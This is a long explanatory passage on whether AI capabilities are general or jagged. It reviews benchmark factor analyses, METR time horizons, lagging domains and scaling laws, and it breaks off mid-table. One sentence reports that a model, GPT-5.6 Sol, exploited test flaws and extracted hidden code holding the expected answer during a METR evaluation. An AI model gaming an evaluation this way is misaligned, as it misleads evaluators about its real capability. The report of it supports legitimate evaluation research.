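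The website Globaia charts a later edition of the data, in which Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 174. GPT-4 scores 122 on the same chart, about four points lower than in the table above, because Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks. The difference between 162.5 and 174 is therefore not a reliable measure of the progress between June and November.

The index can also hide differences between domains. Epoch gives the example of a model whose mathematics results would match an index value of 160, but whose weaker results elsewhere lower its overall value to 155. A highly specialized model can have a low index value and still excel in its own field.

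### One factor or three?

Researchers agree that the first factor is large, but disagree about how many others there are. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined 77 pretrained models that had not been further trained to follow instructions. On eight benchmarks, covering subjects from common sense to programming, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted the second component as reasoning and the third as mainly programming. In earlier studies that they cite, David Ilić found one factor that explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three that together explained 82% on another set of tests.

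More recent papers are also divided on the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also retains one factor, which explains 79.4% of the variance among frontier models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to one factor, but up to three components pass its parallel analysis.

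These results conflict less than they seem to. A dataset can have one factor that explains 70% of the variance and two smaller factors that are also real, so whether to count one factor or three depends on the purpose. One number is a good summary of which models are generally stronger, but predicting a model's score in a particular domain may require the smaller factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* uses three dimensions for its predictions.

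Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialized. He grouped models by release period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. The first component explained 92% of the variance in scores for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released in the following six months, and 64% for models released after that, when reasoning systems arrived.

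The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, so the remaining differences between models on those benchmarks may be mostly noise. When Krakauer added models one at a time without removing the older ones, the first component's share stayed above 90% on the same four benchmarks.

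He also subtracted the general factor from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24, which he reads as a sign of trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The two clearly positive correlations are more informative. They were between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and short programming tasks. They suggest real clusters of skills, but they don't show that a model has to give up one to gain another.

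### Why the correlations may mislead

Some of the correlation comes from comparing models of very different ages. Suppose that old models average 20% on each of two benchmarks and new models average 80%. Within each generation, scores vary by about 10 points and are uncorrelated between the benchmarks. Across an equal number of old and new models, the correlation is 0.9, because the gap between generations is much larger than the differences within them.

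Epoch gives the example of the research organization METR, which estimates the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. If a benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, its ranking can much more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer tested how much release date matters by subtracting its linear trend from each score. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So models that score higher than expected for their release date in one domain still tend to do so in others.

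The effect of time makes the correlations poor evidence for a single underlying ability, because independent abilities that all improved between 2019 and 2025 would produce the same pattern. But the trend over time does show that successive AI systems have improved in the measured domains together.

Model size has a similar effect to age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size. He then built a statistical model that separates size from capabilities, and it predicted performance on new benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method. If larger models are better at most things, a developer can improve performance in many domains by building a larger model, even if the skills have nothing else in common.

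Missing scores are another possible source of error. Epoch filled the gaps in its table with an average of the scores of the five most similar models. A model that resembles strong models on the tests it has taken therefore gets strong scores on the tests it hasn't, so scores may appear to rise together more than they really do. But this can't explain the whole general factor, because Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores and found an even larger first component than Epoch did.

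Developers also know which benchmarks people watch, and may train their models to do well on them. If they do this for twenty popular tests, the scores will rise together even if the training has no effect on anything else. Epoch sees some evidence that the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. One remedy is to keep test questions private. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the testing company Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its combined index from 20% to 45% over two revisions in September 2026.

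Those revisions also show how much a combined score depends on which tests go into it. Before the changes, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 points to 61. Four days later it led 57 to 55, and three days after that the two were level at 53, although neither model had changed. The company had dropped one test that had become too easy and added several others, so the new private questions were not the only cause of the drop in scores. Even with equal totals, the models had different strengths. Fable 5.1 did better in knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra did better in software work and automating office tasks.

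### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A benchmark has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A law exam that mostly rewards fast reading has low construct validity as a test of legal judgement. If many benchmarks actually test the same thing, their scores will correlate even though they are named after very different domains.

The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, argues that it is unsafe to infer the structure of AI capabilities from correlations between scores. Factor analysis has worked well for people because human abilities change little from one generation to the next, and because psychologists spent decades assembling a broad range of tests. Neither condition holds for AI. Factor analysis also misses any skill that every model has or every model lacks, because that skill doesn't distinguish one model from another. If every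 model can read English, for example, an analysis of their scores won't show that reading English matters.

The team instead defined the capabilities in advance. It wrote scoring guides for 18 of them, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and used them to rate how much of each capability a test question requires. It then compared what each of 14 benchmarks was said to measure with what its questions required. The highest validity score was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. Those nine included benchmarks named "Reasoning" and "Data Analysis", and sets of questions from the LSAT and SAT entrance exams.

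The 18 ratings also helped predict which individual questions a model would get right, including questions from types of task not used in the fitting. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so it is uncertain how well the same 18 scales describe current systems.

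Models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, although the team also says it is inconsistent to believe both. Jaggedness is the variation in one model's performance between domains, whereas correlations are based on differences between models. If every model were excellent at exams and poor at controlling robots, and newer models were somewhat better at both, a single factor could account for almost all the variance, and every model would still be jagged.

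The objection that the tests are too narrow is harder to answer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* finds a strong general factor and draws a similar conclusion, taking the close agreement among its ten benchmarks as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. A correlation of 0.73 among popular benchmarks is good evidence that scores rise together on the kinds of tasks those benchmarks cover, but much weaker evidence that they do so in nursing or negotiation.

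### One ability or many investments?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for progress in all of them.

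The history of AI offers evidence for both the contingent world and the deep world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because training on loosely selected web text made them good at language tasks that had previously needed specialized systems.

Ruan and colleagues provide further evidence that scores in different domains depend on something shared. Using only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. The deep explanation predicts this result if developers were not yet training much for agentic work. But programming scores mattered most to the prediction, so the result could also come from an overlap between programming and agentic tasks alone.

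Tests that draw on overlapping skills can produce a general factor even if no single ability underlies them all. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed this explanation for human intelligence tests in 1916. If there are 100 independent small skills and each test draws on a random 60 of them, any two tests share about 36 skills. Their scores then correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, and the first component of 17 such tests would account for about 62% of the variance. Training any one skill would raise scores on many tests, but not on all of them. This explanation lies between Epoch's two worlds and seems more plausible than either.

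Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. If one ability drove everything, Anthropic's success with agentic programming should have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics too, and it did not. Developers are also spending heavily on training material for particular industries. Epoch regards neither point as strong evidence. Developers might buy such material, for example, even if training on it helped in other fields.

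Both explanations predict continued improvement in the domains developers care about, as long as funding lasts. If the deep explanation is right, progress in one domain brings progress in the rest at no extra cost. Under the contingent explanation, developers must pay for every gain separately, and the domains without paying customers fall behind.

### Tests that nobody trained for

To tell the two explanations apart, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. In the deep world, models with a higher index value should do better on such a test from the start. In the contingent world, scores should be unrelated to the index until developers begin to work on the task. The comparison should involve models of similar age and size, for the reasons given above. A low score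 alone would not show which explanation is right, because the test might be hard for every model.

Such a test is hard to find. Outsiders don't know what developers used in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also get more attention than tests on which they do as expected, which makes surprising failures look more common than they are.

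One candidate from 2026 is EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems can learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they struggle to do so. This suggests that high scores elsewhere do not bring mastery of an unfamiliar game. To decide between the explanations, we would also need to know whether models with higher index values struggle less.

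Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. Anthropic says the new model is better at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. If that is right, the gain would be strong support for a shared ability, because robot control is far from the text and code on which general-purpose models mostly train.

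However, the claim comes from the developer, and its wording allows other explanations. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's announcement, which refers to "robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". A model could meet that description after training on other robotics tasks, or on related material such as camera images and simulated movement. Developers could also have prepared for RoboDojo, since it is a public benchmark.

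Fable 5.2 gained 37 points on RoboDojo but only about 14 on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, where it rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. The larger gain might come from targeted work on vision or robotics, which would fit the contingent explanation. But if RoboDojo scores are very sensitive to general capability, a modest improvement in that capability could also produce the larger gain. Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another can distinguish these possibilities better than published scores can, because the researchers know what the training contained.

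## How far apart are the domains, and do the lagging ones catch up?

In 2025, the best AI models could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two. When they had to operate a computer through its screen, they reached the same success rate only on tasks that take a person a minute or two. Many lagging domains have improved quickly since then, but the leading ones have kept improving too.

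Measuring how far apart the domains are requires a unit that means roughly the same thing in programming as in driving, and correlations between benchmarks don't provide one. METR uses the time people need to complete a task.

### The time horizon

A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

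For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and averages their successful times. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's horizon, and β is a slope. This is the item response formula again, with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β.

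In METR's own tests, the average slope is roughly 0.6. An agent with that slope and a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes, and its 99% horizon about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require a large number of very short tasks.

In January 2026, METR estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The best horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. These estimates are rough. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable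 because its test had too few tasks of that length.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis but treated the human times as uncertain, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

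Cheating has also made the horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how those runs were counted.

Even within software, a horizon averages very uneven results. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

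### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

METR's own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's driver-assistance software.

In software, science questions and competition mathematics, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model clicks and types in programs or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

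The time horizon was a poor measure for some domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taken at face value, these scores imply a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a longer video isn't necessarily harder to answer questions about, and a person who can skip through it may need only a few minutes.

The comparison dates from 2025, and much of its data is weak. METR had no measured human times for many of the benchmarks. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, one researcher timed himself on 28 problems, and for competitive programming he relied on how long such problems had taken him when preparing for job interviews.

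Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6. This assumption affects the horizon estimate most when a model scores far above or below 50%. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people 10 minutes and a model completes 80% of them. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 50 minutes, but with a slope of 1.2 it is only 22. This makes the figure for computer use particularly uncertain. Such errors could explain small differences between domains, but they are too small to explain a factor of 40 to 100.

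### Two meanings of catching up

Suppose the leading domain has a horizon of 100 minutes and the lagging one a horizon of 2 minutes. If both horizons double every four months, the leader's stays 50 times as long, but the lagging domain reaches the leader's present level after log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months. If the lagging domain's horizon doubles every 20 months instead, this takes more than nine years.

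| Months from now | Leader, doubling every 4 months | Laggard, doubling every 4 months | Laggard, doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 13 hours | 16 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 24 | 107 hours | 2 hours | 4.6 minutes |
| 36 | 853 hours | 17 hours | 7 minutes |

When the lagging domain improves more slowly, the ratio between the domains grows from 50 to about 7,400 in three years. Every domain in the table improves in both cases, but whether they improve evenly depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in minutes. When both domains double every four months, the ratio between them stays constant, but the difference in minutes also doubles every four months.

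A lagging domain catches up only if it doubles faster than the leading one. If the leading domain doubles every T₁ months and the lagging domain every T₂ months, an r-fold gap closes after log₂ r / (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) months. A lagging domain that doubled every three months would need more than five and a half years to close a 50-fold gap with a leading domain that doubled every four.

The gap between domains matters for a project that needs every skill at once, because the slowest domain determines when the project can be done. METR makes this point about the automation of AI research, where progress on the last skills to be automated may decide the timing. The gap doesn't matter to someone who only wants an AI system to do an hour of office work, since they are waiting for progress in that domain alone.

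The domains' growth rates may also diverge. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Progress in the lagging domains since 2025

Scores have risen fastest on interactive puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in small, game-like worlds without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best general model scored about 0.5%. In the foundation's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

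GPT-6 Astra's more famous score of 99.9% came from a different *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the higher score relied on a special harness that rival developers could not use, while the 62.7% came from the neutral one. Only the lower score can be compared with the results from March and July. The 37-point difference shows that a low score can come from the software around a model as well as from the model.

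ARC-AGI-3's puzzle worlds are closed and fully predictable, so a high score doesn't prove that a system can learn in an office or a hospital. A newer model may also improve in some respects and get worse in others. Zvi, in *AI #197*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than the earlier GPT-6 Astra but less useful in many ways, though this is one user's impression.

Claude Fable 5.2's RoboDojo score was a similar jump for robotics, but the test uses a simulated robot. A real one also has to cope with worn joints, slippery objects and people who get in its way.

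Computer use shows how a small weakness can cause a large gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The models often had a sound plan but missed the button. If a task needs ten correct clicks, a model that makes each one with 90% accuracy completes the task 35% of the time. At 98% accuracy, it succeeds 82% of the time.

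The scoring rule affects how large such a gain looks. *Binary scoring* gives credit only for a finished task, while *partial scoring* also gives credit for completed steps. If a model earned a tenth of the credit for each correct click before its first mistake, the same improvement in accuracy would raise its score from 59% to 90%. Partial scores therefore make a model look closer to finishing office work than it is, and they are not comparable with binary scores from another test.

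OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra set records in using computer programs autonomously. Programming has improved too, so these records don't show how far computer use still lags behind it.

Driving is the clearest case of slow progress, although the evidence is poor. METR used the average distance Teslas drove before the driver had to take over, as reported by owners and tracking apps. Owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well, and METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

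A 50% horizon is also a strange standard for a car. If the software needs help once an hour on average, at a constant rate, it has a 50% chance of driving for 42 minutes without help, but a 99% chance of driving for only 36 seconds without it. Tesla's software is also a separate system from the language models in the other comparisons. Its slow progress shows that some domains are harder to improve in than others, but not that a general model got better at mathematics without getting better at driving.

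### Work that requires judgement

Newer measurements have found gaps within the domain where AI systems are supposed to be strongest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Because these are first measurements, they don't show whether the gaps are closing.

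OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses measurements from the company's own research staff to estimate that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success grew slightly more on the longer, harder tasks, by a factor of 3.6 compared with 2.9 on the shorter ones. Differences between kinds of work remained large. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

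Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that company data of this kind contradict METR's chart. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's measurements are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, and he believes the gap is growing.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who already knows the work might be up to ten times faster. The 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If an agent had a one-hour horizon and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and 15% of its tasks were broken or too vague, its measured 80% horizon would fall to about two and a half minutes with no change in its ability. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for such tasks and says that the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect his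 overall conclusions. Even so, a gap of more than tenfold would mean that agents are well behind on real research compared with the tidy tasks in METR's chart, as one would expect from METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Strengths and gaps in one profile

The domains can also be compared by score instead of time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, gives each a maximum of 10 points, and scores GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

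| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved, three stayed the same and none got worse. The total score more than doubled, but the gains were uneven. The gap between the best and worst abilities grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, which means learning something from recent experience and retaining it.

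Both models are now old, and the profile excludes physical skills. A score of 10 means only that a model has reached the level of a well-educated adult, so any further gains in mathematics would not appear in the table.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct measure of unevenness. For each task, the researchers calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, capping extreme values. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these scores across tasks. A model equally far above the human average on every task would have an index of 0, as would a model equally far below it.

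The worked example has only two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored above average in both, by 2.29 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.47 in visual puzzles. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because scores improved much more in visual puzzles than in mathematics.

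Some of this smoothing arises because the mathematics test has a maximum of 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.2, so its successor could have scored at most half a standard deviation higher, however much better it was at mathematics. A lagging domain can seem to catch up because scores in the leading domain are already close to the test's maximum.

### How averages can improve while gaps remain

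The economist Joshua Gans has built a mathematical model in which every task can get easier for an AI system without any change in relative unevenness. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, pictures tasks as points along a line. The system knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers between them. If a gap between two known points has length X, and a task is at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

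d(X − d)/X.

The error is zero at the known points and reaches its maximum of X/4 in the middle of the gap.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag between the pylons. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user with a random task is more likely to land in a large gap than a simple average of the gaps suggests.

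Scaling adds known points. With twice as many pylons, the spans become 1 and 4 metres, and the largest errors fall from 0.5 and 2 to 0.25 and 1. Both errors halve, so the larger is still four times the smaller. Gans proves that scaling in his model never raises the error on any task. He also proves that when the points lie at random, scaling doesn't change the spread of the gaps relative to their average.

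With random points, some tasks don't improve at all, because no new point falls in their gap. His assumptions imply that doubling the number of points leaves the error unchanged on a quarter of all tasks.

The model shows how rising averages and surprising failures can coexist, but it isn't evidence that scaling works this way. No task can get worse in the model because new points never displace old ones, whereas a real network stores everything in the same weights. The model also assumes that developers add points evenly along the line. Gans notes that uneven coverage would leave some regions persistently hard even for a very large system. If developers instead filled the largest gaps, relative unevenness would fall.

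### Do people choose tests because models fail them?

A sceptic can reply that the gaps look larger than they are, because benchmark designers look for tasks that current models do badly. METR notes that the creators of some visual puzzles deliberately made them harder for AI than for people. Suppose a model's strength relative to people varied randomly across 100 domains, following a normal distribution. The weakest domain would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. If researchers published only that result, the model would look much more uneven than it is.

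The same selection can exaggerate how much the lagging domains catch up. Scores that start near zero on a new test can only rise, and publicity encourages developers to work on it. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a conspicuous weakness can shrink within six months, but weaker evidence that an obscure one will. METR also suspects a bias in the other direction, with people building benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon and leaving the slow domains unmeasured.

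However, selection can't explain all the gaps. Tesla developed its software for practical use, and OpenAI's staff gave agents tasks they wanted done. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from research on people, and GPT-5's scores still ranged from 0 to 10. A gap on a deliberately difficult test is also real if people can do the task and the model can't, though it may be less common or important than its publicity suggests.

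The gap is more uncertain for work that has no suitable test. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely mostly on skills that its nine benchmarks leave out. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, more than the factor of 40 to 100 it found between programming and computer use.

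## Does more training compute improve every domain?

More training compute improves performance in most domains researchers have measured, but at different rates, and it barely helps with a few tasks. The evidence comes mainly from *scaling laws*, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs of different sizes. Most of these formulas describe average loss, which can fall even if one domain isn't improving.

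### The standard scaling law

The most widely used formula is the Chinchilla law, named after a model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Its usual form, which Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) also give in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, is

L(s, t) ≈ E + A/s^a + B/t^b,

where L is the loss, s is the number of parameters in the model and t is the number of tokens it trains on. E is a floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The term A/s^a is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/t^b is the extra loss from having too little text. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the exponents a and b from training runs.

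The exponents determine how quickly the extra loss shrinks. If a is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has about half the size-related loss, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The loss from too little text stays the same, so developers have to increase both the model's size and the amount of text.

Training a model with s parameters on t tokens takes about 6st FLOP, or six operations per parameter for each token. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If developers divide their compute between parameters and tokens so that both kinds of extra loss shrink at the same rate, the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−c), where C is compute and c = ab/(a + b). With a and b both at 0.3, c is 0.15.

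These laws summarize experiments. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that their exponents may not be universal, and that even the shape of the formula may result from how researchers fit it to the data.

### What a small exponent costs

Halving the loss above the floor requires 2^(1/c) times as much compute. If the exponent c is 0.05, that is 2²⁰, or about a million times as much. Ten times as much compute would reduce this loss by only 11%.

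The philosopher Toby Ord asks in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) whether this is good or bad news. He uses the exponent of 0.05 from OpenAI's original 2020 scaling paper, in which the loss fell from 6 to 3 as compute rose about a millionfold. The whole loss halves because that law has no floor, meaning a level below which the loss cannot fall. With a floor of 2, only the part above the floor would halve, so a loss of 6 would fall only to 4.

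If accuracy means the reciprocal of loss, training compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, whereas computer scientists rarely work with methods whose resource needs grow faster than the third power. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He doesn't find it remarkable that each was noticeably better, because we would normally expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

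Large companies could afford training runs thousands of times bigger than any previous one, and a system that could do much of the world's work might repay the cost. A model's financial value may also rise much faster than its accuracy. Ord concludes that AI has progressed impressively over time but poorly per unit of compute, and that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

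He is right that lowering the loss takes a lot of compute, but loss is a poor guide to how useful the improvement is. Under the 2020 law, the roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would by itself lower the loss by only about 35%, yet nobody who used both models would call the difference small. One reason is that small gains on each token add up. If the loss on a 100-token passage falls by 0.1 per token, the whole passage becomes about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable under the model.

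### Comparing two domains

A small exponent makes improvement expensive, but the loss can still fall in every domain. To find out whether the gaps between domains close, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared separate scaling laws for different kinds of text. If F is training compute, the laws for two domains are

L₁(F) = α₁F^(−β₁) and L₂(F) = α₂F^(−β₂),

where α sets the level of the loss and β is the rate at which it falls. Neither law has a floor. Dividing the second by the first gives the *relative scaling law*,

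G(F) = L₂(F)/L₁(F) = (α₂/α₁) × F^(β₁ − β₂) = γF^Δβ.

Here γ is α₂/α₁, the initial disparity, and Δβ is β₁ − β₂. If domain 2 starts with the higher loss, it catches up when Δβ is negative and falls further behind when Δβ is positive. With Δβ = 0.01, for example, the ratio grows by about 2.3% for every tenfold increase in compute, even if the loss is falling in both domains.

Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets. CommonPile contains openly licensed and public-domain text, DCLM Baseline contains filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC combines web pages with machine-written rephrasings of them. Compute budgets ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget, they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run used the same compute. They then used the best combination of model size and amount of text for the scaling law.

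### Academic subjects converge, but some regional Englishes don't

The researchers compared academic subjects using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They divided it into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), humanities, social sciences and a miscellaneous group that includes health and business. Loss fell in all four groups, and the gap between STEM and the other three narrowed. In models trained on CommonPile, the other three started 16% to 29% behind STEM and ended within 5% of it. In models trained on DCLM Baseline, the humanities gap narrowed from 21% to 12%, and the miscellaneous group caught up with STEM.

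With Nemotron-CC, the STEM loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute rose a hundredfold, while the humanities loss fell from 3.16 to an expected 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss therefore fell from 1.290 to 1.032. Since compute rose by two orders of magnitude,

Δβ = log₁₀(1.032/1.290)/2 ≈ −0.048.

The separate exponents are about 0.098 for STEM and 0.146 for the humanities, so halving the loss would take about 1,200 times as much compute in STEM and about 110 times as much in the humanities. Both figures are far below a million, so the compute needed depends heavily on the text being predicted.

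The results for regional varieties of English were less even. The researchers measured loss on written texts from the International Corpus of English, which collects comparable samples from different countries. Every variety improved, but some improved faster or slower than American English. For each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English improved by 0.3% to 0.5% relative to American English, while Sri Lankan English fell 0.5% to 0.9% further behind and Nigerian English fell 0.3% to 0.8% further behind. Singaporean English kept pace.

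Across ten varieties of English, the rate correlated with the number of English speakers online in each country when the corpus was collected, at between 0.82 and 0.84 depending on the training data. A likely explanation is that varieties with more speakers online appear more often in web text. But ten countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and the researchers didn't measure how much of each variety the training data contained.

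Model size seems to affect the gaps between varieties more than the amount of training text does. When Held and colleagues trained a small model on more text without enlarging it, all the varieties improved together and the gaps hardly changed. Enlarging the model while keeping the amount of text fixed did change the gaps. A developer who wants to know whether more compute will help a lagging variety catch up therefore needs to know whether it will go toward a larger model or more text.

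### Some skills need larger models and others need more text

Cai and colleagues found a similar difference between skills. They analysed 285 models on 12 benchmarks and estimated how four underlying skills depended on model size and the amount of training text. They used the logarithms of both, so the coefficients below compare the effects of equal proportional increases. The coefficients can be compared within a row but not necessarily between rows.

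| Skill | Effect of model size | Effect of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
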